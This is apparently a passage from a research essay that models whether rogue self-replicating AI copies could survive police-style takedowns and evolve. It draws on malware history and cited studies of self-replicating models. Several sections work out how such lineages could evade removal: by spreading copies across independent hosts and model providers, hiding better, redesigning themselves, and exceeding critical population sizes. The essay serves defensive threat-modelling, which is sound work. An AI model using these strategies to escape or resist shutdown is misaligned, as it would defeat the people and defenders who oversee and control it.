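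Deterring customers seems to have worked better than shutting down suppliers. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that these attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues describe earlier work which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The benefit disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

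The contrast between the two rounds of seizures may reflect selection. Almost half of the services did not return after the first round, and nine of the 11 seized in the second round had survived the first. All of them returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, the services that remained after the first round were harder to eliminate, although their operators had also had five months to prepare.

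### Sality

Unlike Lumma, Sality spreads by itself, which makes it more like a rogue AI. It infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). On 31 August 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized its domains, and the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation helped cut the infected machines off from the botnet's operator.

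CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports that more than 15,000 machines lost contact. The figure of 11 million counts every device that Sality had ever infected, so the difference between the two numbers does not necessarily mean that Sality had shrunk or become better at hiding. Without yearly figures, one cannot tell whether it spread more slowly over time.

Kapko attributes Sality's long survival to its structure. The infected computers passed commands to one another, so there was no central server for police to seize. Concealment from defenders does not explain its survival, because security researchers had known about Sality since 2003, and Europol traces the work that led to the takedown back to 2017. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, quotes a CrowdStrike researcher who called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company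 had ever carried out.

Sality therefore suggests that malware can also survive by being hard to remove after discovery, instead of by copying fast or hiding. The models of speed and hiding leave this out because they treat finding a copy and removing it as one event. CrowdStrike says the operator cannot recover the botnet. That may be right, but only three months have passed since the Sality operation, and Emotet took ten months to return.

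### Faster, quieter or neither?

The table compares the four cases in which malware or a criminal service returned after a takedown and someone recorded how it had changed.

| Target | Time until return | Did it spread or set up faster? | Was it quieter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | 10 months, and a year before bot numbers climbed | No, it had fewer daily bots than in 2019 | At first, but mass emailing resumed |
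| Lumma, May 2025 | Weeks | No sign of it, targeting only returned to its usual level | Yes, sellers and servers became harder to track |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | 6 months | Unknown | Yes, its control servers became harder to trace |
| Attack-for-hire sites, 2022–2023 | Hours to days | New sites went up faster the second time | No, most kept recognisable names |

Greater concealment is somewhat more common than greater speed, but there are only four cases and the columns cover different things. For Emotet, "quieter" refers to the volume of email, while for Lumma and DanaBot it refers mainly to the people and servers in control. Testing the trade-off would require measuring how fast the malware copied itself and how easily defenders could find it, both before and after a takedown, and none of the studies did this.

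Counting detections cannot fill the gap, because the count falls when malware hides better as well as when there is less of it. Seized servers can provide a count that depends less on detection. The servers that police seized in November 2026 held credentials from 6.4 million victims, including any whose infections had gone unnoticed. However, such records cover only a single moment and only the criminals who lost their servers.

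The record also over-represents malware that survived takedowns. Researchers write about Emotet and Lumma because they came back, while a family that vanishes after its first takedown may never receive a follow-up report. Most malware studies lack data on the families that never returned, but the attack-for-hire data include services that never returned and show how large the bias can be. In the first round of takedowns, 25 of the 48 services returned, and their median time to return was 19 hours. If we treat the other 23 as taking forever, the median for all 48 is close to the slowest return.

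People also redesign malware on purpose. Lumma's lead developer wrote on a criminal forum in May 2025 that the team had restored access to its server and closed the weakness that he believed the police had used. One such decision can change every later copy at once, which selection among guppies could not do. The quick move to quieter channels is therefore evidence of what intelligent operators choose under pressure, but weak evidence of what blind selection would produce. It could still be relevant to AI systems that can plan their own redesign.

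Selection among whole families or operators is more plausible, because some give up and others continue. But those that continue may do so because they have money, skill or a base in a country that does not cooperate with foreign police. Lumma's developer said he kept his server because it was beyond the authorities' reach. These advantages have little to do with how fast a program copies itself.

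Most of these takedowns also removed control servers but left the malware on victims' machines. Defenders took over the control channels of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, more than a decade ago. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years later, despite extensive efforts to clean them. Many routers also remained compromised two years after defenders disrupted another botnet, VPNFilter. Leftover bots do limited harm if nobody can send them orders, but a rogue AI copy that carried its own weights would need no orders. Defenders would have to remove it from every machine, and cleaning infected machines is the part of takedowns they have done least well.

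## Would rogue AI lineages survive takedowns long enough to evolve?

The comparisons of fast, slow and hidden copiers so far have assumed that these types exist and last long enough for one to replace another. Natural selection needs inherited differences that affect how many offspring survive, and enough generations for the better type to spread. Rogue copies would almost certainly multiply at unequal rates, because takedowns would rarely remove every type equally. It is less certain that the copies would inherit differences, or that their lineages would last for enough generations.

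### What would a copy inherit?

If copies have exactly the same weights, instructions and code as their parent, selection has no differences to act on. Takedowns could then change the number of copies but not their traits. If several different lineages had escaped, takedowns could favour one over another but could not produce a new type.

Many copies would probably differ from their parents. *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent alters what it passes on whenever it adds to the text files that define it. These files can change freely and still work, and agents can also combine them, so one copy could inherit from several others. Retraining a copy's weights would also create differences, but it takes far more computing power than editing text.

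A lineage could even keep some of its traits while moving to a different model. In the LessWrong post *persona self replication experiment*, experimenters trained GPT-4o to support a persona, a consistent character that a model adopts. They then had the persona direct its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o and to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another company. The persona carried over to both, and the original had trouble telling the new version from itself. This is a weak test of likeness because a model may be a poor judge of its own character. Skills may carry over less well than character because they depend heavily on the new model.

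*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) measured inheritance directly in very small models. Each model writes out code that, when run, trains a new model to write the same code. Any mistakes in the writing act as mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies of their parent. All the others failed to reproduce, because almost any change broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, so that some mutations would be harmless. In one mutant the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error.

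Selection could also improve these models. Hintze started a population of 100 from an ancestor that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the figure was 92%, mainly because two mutations had spread to every model that could still reproduce. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models able to reproduce in generations 1 to 3.

In another run, Hintze chose parents purely by how quickly they replicated. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. The rule for choosing parents caused this extinction, and a rogue lineage would gain nothing from making useless copies quickly. Still, the result shows that how fast a lineage starts new copies can be a misleading measure of its success.

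Hintze also tried copying the weights directly and changing a few of them at random. None of the 400 populations came close to mastering a simple game within the limit of 5,000 generations. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 others stopped mutating because mutations had disabled the line of code that caused them. Hintze argues that selection favours accurate copying, and that software, unlike an organism, can come to copy itself perfectly and so stop evolving.

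These models had at most 1.2 million parameters, and nobody was trying to remove them. In Hintze's one test with a larger model, of 0.6 billion parameters, the parent trained its offspring from scratch. After about two days of training on a data-centre graphics processor, the offspring beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. A capable rogue AI would therefore do much better to copy its weights exactly, and most inherited differences would probably be in its instructions, notes and code.

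### Would this be natural selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early version of the evolutionary argument in 2023, when he argued that competition among AI developers would favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubted this in 2025, arguing that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and that people who choose which AI systems to keep could select for obedience, as they did with farm animals. Their doubts have less force for rogue lineages, since no human chooses which copies reproduce, but still apply in part if the copies design their own successors.

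*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyzes how selection works in that case. One round of redesign could produce a successor that has little in common with its parent, whereas mutations in DNA are mostly small and random. Harris therefore models evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the computing power its successors receive. A program may also have a lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation.

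A lineage's long-run growth rate, called its lineage exponent, matters more than its immediate fitness. Suppose one program's descendants multiply by 3 and by 0.5 in alternate generations. Their geometric average growth is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22 per generation, so they are eventually outnumbered by a lineage that always multiplies by 1.3.

In this theory, fitness may not rise at all, because each program could design a worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself exactly. Exact copying can therefore preserve an improvement, though it cannot create one. A rogue lineage that usually copied its files exactly and occasionally edited them might come close to meeting the second condition.

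Harris assumes that humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get, but for a rogue lineage, takedowns and the supply of hosts would determine this. That change alone does not affect the proof. However, the proof also requires a locked copy to keep the same fitness in every later generation, and defenders who learned to recognise a successful type would lower its fitness. The theory also tracks average numbers, so it leaves out the chance that a small population dies out by bad luck.

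### How long would selection take?

If a rare type outgrows a common one by the same factor in every time step, the number of steps it needs to draw level is

steps = ln(common copies ÷ rare copies) ÷ ln(advantage per step).

In the two-copier example, the ratio of early to late copiers grows by a factor of 1.155 per step, as long as takedowns remove the same share of both types. If there are 1,000 late copiers for each early one, the early type needs ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.155), or about 48 steps, to match the late type in number. A type that started at one in a million would need only twice as long. The size of the advantage matters more, since a type that gained 1% per step would need almost 700 steps from one in 1,000.

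One step in this example is one generation of early copiers. The time it takes therefore depends on how quickly they copy:

| Time per generation | Time for the rare type to draw level |
|---|---|
| 54 minutes, as in a staged test by Air and colleagues | 43 hours |
| 1 day | 7 weeks |
| 1 week | 11 months |
| 1 month | 4 years |

If copies spread as fast as they did in the staged test, selection could finish well within the 10 days a company typically takes to detect an intrusion. If each copy had to earn money for a month before adding a new server, selection would need years of steady pressure from takedowns, and there are few examples of that in the history of malware. Police seized attack-for-hire websites in two rounds five months apart, and the Emotet botnet returned ten months after its takedown.

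A single police action also selects only once. Suppose it removes 90% of loud copies and 45% of hidden ones, making the ratio of hidden to loud copies 5.5 times what it was. If the loud type then outgrows the hidden one by a factor of 1.155 per generation, the ratio returns to its old level in about 12 generations, or three months if each generation takes a week. Actions a year apart might therefore leave little lasting change in the mix. Continuous searching is more likely to change a population's traits than occasional large operations, even if both remove the same number of copies over a year.

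### Changing without waiting for selection

A copy that can plan might notice that defenders had closed several related accounts, slow its copying the same day and pass on the new instruction. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimated how much time this kind of change could save.

In the model, only one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. A lineage does best when it splits its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The environment then changes so that one action succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best split. The table gives the average number of generations until the population recovers 99% of the growth it lost.

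| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Offspring also inherit what their parents learned | 22 |
| Copies also try out one variant of themselves per generation | 6.2 |
| Copies try out ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the better type starts out rare. By the logarithmic rule above, it needs about 114 of the 145 generations to become as common as the other type.

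The exact figures depend on the assumptions that individuals close 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and that every variant they try moves in the right direction. If they closed less than about 8% of the gap, selection alone would be faster in the long run than inherited learning.

Real copies might also misjudge what gets them caught. A lineage might make its network traffic less noticeable when defenders were tracing its payments. Lo and Zhao show that when copies judge their variants by the wrong standard, trying more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour faster. Selection can still correct the mistake, because it depends on which copies survive, but only if some copies already behave correctly. The correction is slowest when the mistake is small.

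### Dying out before adapting

A type can gain on its rivals and still die out. In the harshest version of the two-copier example, only 20% of copies survive each step, and the number of early copiers falls by 20% per step while the number of late copiers falls by 31%. If the population starts with one early copier and 1,000 late ones, the late type is down to about one copy after 19 steps, and the early type has probably died out long before that. The population therefore disappears before the 48 steps that selection needs.

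In what biologists call evolutionary rescue, a shrinking population survives because a better-suited type spreads in time. A rogue AI population would need a type that can grow despite the takedowns, because one that only shrinks more slowly than the rest would still die out.

For example, suppose takedowns reduce the ordinary type's growth factor to 0.8, but one copy in 1,000 belongs to a hardier type with a growth factor of 1.1. Even the hardier type can die out by chance while it is rare. If the number of copies each leaves varies at random around the average (a Poisson distribution), a single hardier copy has about an 18% chance of founding a lasting lineage.

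| Copies when takedowns begin | Hardier copies among them | Chance that the hardier type survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | usually none | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 86% |

The same takedowns would therefore probably end a population of 1,000 but only delay one of 10,000. On average, the larger population would fall to about 150 copies by step 24, then recover and pass 10,000 again a little after step 70. Defenders might reasonably stop at the lowest point, having removed more than 98% of the copies, but about two thirds of the remaining copies would belong to the hardier type.

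If someone restores a lineage from an old backup, it escapes extinction but comes back with its old traits, which can undo whatever the takedowns had selected for. That would not help defenders much if whoever restored it also fixed the weakness that had let defenders find it.

### Takedowns that hit many copies at once

So far, we have assumed that each copy faces a separate risk. But copies may share a hosting company, a payment account or a model provider, and one company's decision can then remove most of a lineage. In their work on coevolution, Lo and Zhao treat a coordinated shutdown as a shock of this kind. With such shocks, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of the growth factor wins in the long run, even if another has a higher average growth factor.

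Suppose lineage A runs on shared hosts and doubles each period, but in one period out of ten a takedown removes 95% of its copies. Lineage B spreads its copies over independent hosts, which slows its growth to 1.7-fold per period before takedown losses. Takedowns remove 9.5% of B's copies every period, the same share that A loses on average.

| | Lineage A, shared hosts | Lineage B, independent hosts |
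|---|---|---|
| Growth factor in a normal period | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| Growth factor in a period with a mass takedown | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| Average growth factor | 1.81 | 1.54 |
| Average logarithm of the growth factor | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Lineage B wins in the long run, although A has the higher average growth factor. Growth multiplies from one period to the next, so a single loss of 95% cancels more than four doublings. Ten periods show where A's high average comes from:

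| Mass takedowns in ten periods | Probability | Copies of A per original copy | Copies of B per original copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1,024 | 74 |
| One | 39% | 51 | 74 |
| Two or more | 26% | fewer than 3 | 74 |

A's average is high because it is lucky in 35% of cases. B is ahead in the rest, but its advantage can take a very long time to show. Even after 100 periods, or about two years if each period lasts a week, B leads in only about 65% of cases. So defenders who saw A grow rapidly over a few months could not conclude that mass takedowns had failed to select against it.

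Some lineages could do better still by using both kinds of host. If copies chose their hosts at random each period, with a 63% chance of a shared one, the lineage's average logarithm of growth would be 0.50, higher than A's or B's. Lo and Zhao use the same principle to explain why a mixture of behaviours can outgrow either behaviour alone. The mixture gives up some growth in good periods to avoid ruin in bad ones.

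Mass takedowns can therefore favour lineages that spread their risk, even if they don't copy faster or hide better. B's copies are no harder to find than A's, but finding one does not lead to the rest. If a takedown removes every copy of A instead of 95%, A dies out unless someone restores it. Agents that depend on a single model provider could lose every copy at once in this way, though *Personality self-replicators* notes that they can switch to another model and provider. To benefit from this, they would have to spread over several providers before the shutdown.

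### A population too small to grow

Small populations may also shrink because their members have too few others to work with. In the simple equation from Crawley and Tanaka, each copy works alone. Their main model lets the copies cooperate on one joint attempt per interval, and larger groups succeed more often:

τ · d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

As before, μ is the fraction of the *N* copies that disappear during an attempt of length τ. The joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ copies per existing copy on average. The probability of success is

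*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)⁻ᵝ,

where *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ copies, and β measures how much extra members help.

As in the simple equation, growth requires a success rate above μ/κ. If *p*₀ is below that level and κ is greater than μ, there is a critical population size:

*N*_crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population below a critical size shrinks, while one above it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

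In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate, but growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463. The laboratory would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that the model could not spread in larger numbers.

Defenders could use the threshold to end a population before its traits shifted. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, if they cut a population to 50 copies, it would shrink to a single copy in about 34 intervals without any increase in routine takedowns. A type that made up one in 1,000 copies before the cut would probably be missing from those 50.

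Whether a lineage recovers also depends on how many copies survive the initial mass takedown. Removing 95% of 5,000 copies leaves 250, which then decline, while removing 95% of 20,000 leaves 1,000, which grow back. In this example, a small increase in routine removals also raises the critical size sharply, from 463 copies when defenders remove 20% per interval to about 2,900 when they remove 25%.

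Hiding slightly better has an equally large effect in the other direction. If a population lost 18% of its copies per interval instead of 20%, its critical size would fall to about 230. A cut to 300 copies would therefore end the ordinary population but not the better-hidden one. Crawley and Tanaka's model keeps the mix of copies fixed, so it does not describe how a population would evolve from one type to the other.

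The evidence for the threshold is still limited. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents that had to exploit known software flaws. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, which would put the critical size in the example at about 1,800 down to about 90. Each estimate uses only three group sizes, and none of the tests measured whether agents could add new copies.

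There is also no threshold if a single copy succeeds often enough to replace its own losses. In the example, raising the success rate of the 16 agents from 10% to 15% lowers the critical size to about 90. At 20%, even the 16 agents replace their losses. Models have improved quickly at staged replication tests, so a threshold that protects defenders one year might not exist the next.

### Do defenders remove a constant fraction?

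The model assumes that the fraction of copies lost per interval, μ, does not depend on the population size, *N*. That is reasonable when copies run out of money or their credentials expire, but less so for detection, because a growing population can overwhelm a small security team or provoke a bigger response. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with *N* but do not work out the consequences. The table shows them for their example, with κ set to 1.

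| Copies that disappear per interval | When the population grows |
|---|---|
| Always 20% | above 463 copies |
| 20%, but never more than 50 copies | above about 270 copies |
| 20%, plus one percentage point for every 1,000 copies | between about 570 and 7,400 copies |
| 20%, plus one percentage point for every 100 copies | never |

The threshold still exists in the first three cases, but its position changes, and in the third the population stops growing at about 7,400 copies. In the last case the response strengthens so quickly that cooperation never catches up. Small changes in how defenders respond therefore matter as much as the agents' abilities. Nobody has measured these loss rates for rogue AI, and the malware record is not enough to settle the question, because most police actions left the infections in place.

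Losses may also come in bursts, as they do for lineage A. Cooperation could make bursts more likely, because copies that share discoveries need a common channel, such as the message board in the Hugging Face attack. Defenders who found that channel could trace many copies through it at once, or close it and leave the remaining copies to work alone. A lineage that cut the links between its copies would be safer from mass takedowns but would lose the help that lets a large population grow.
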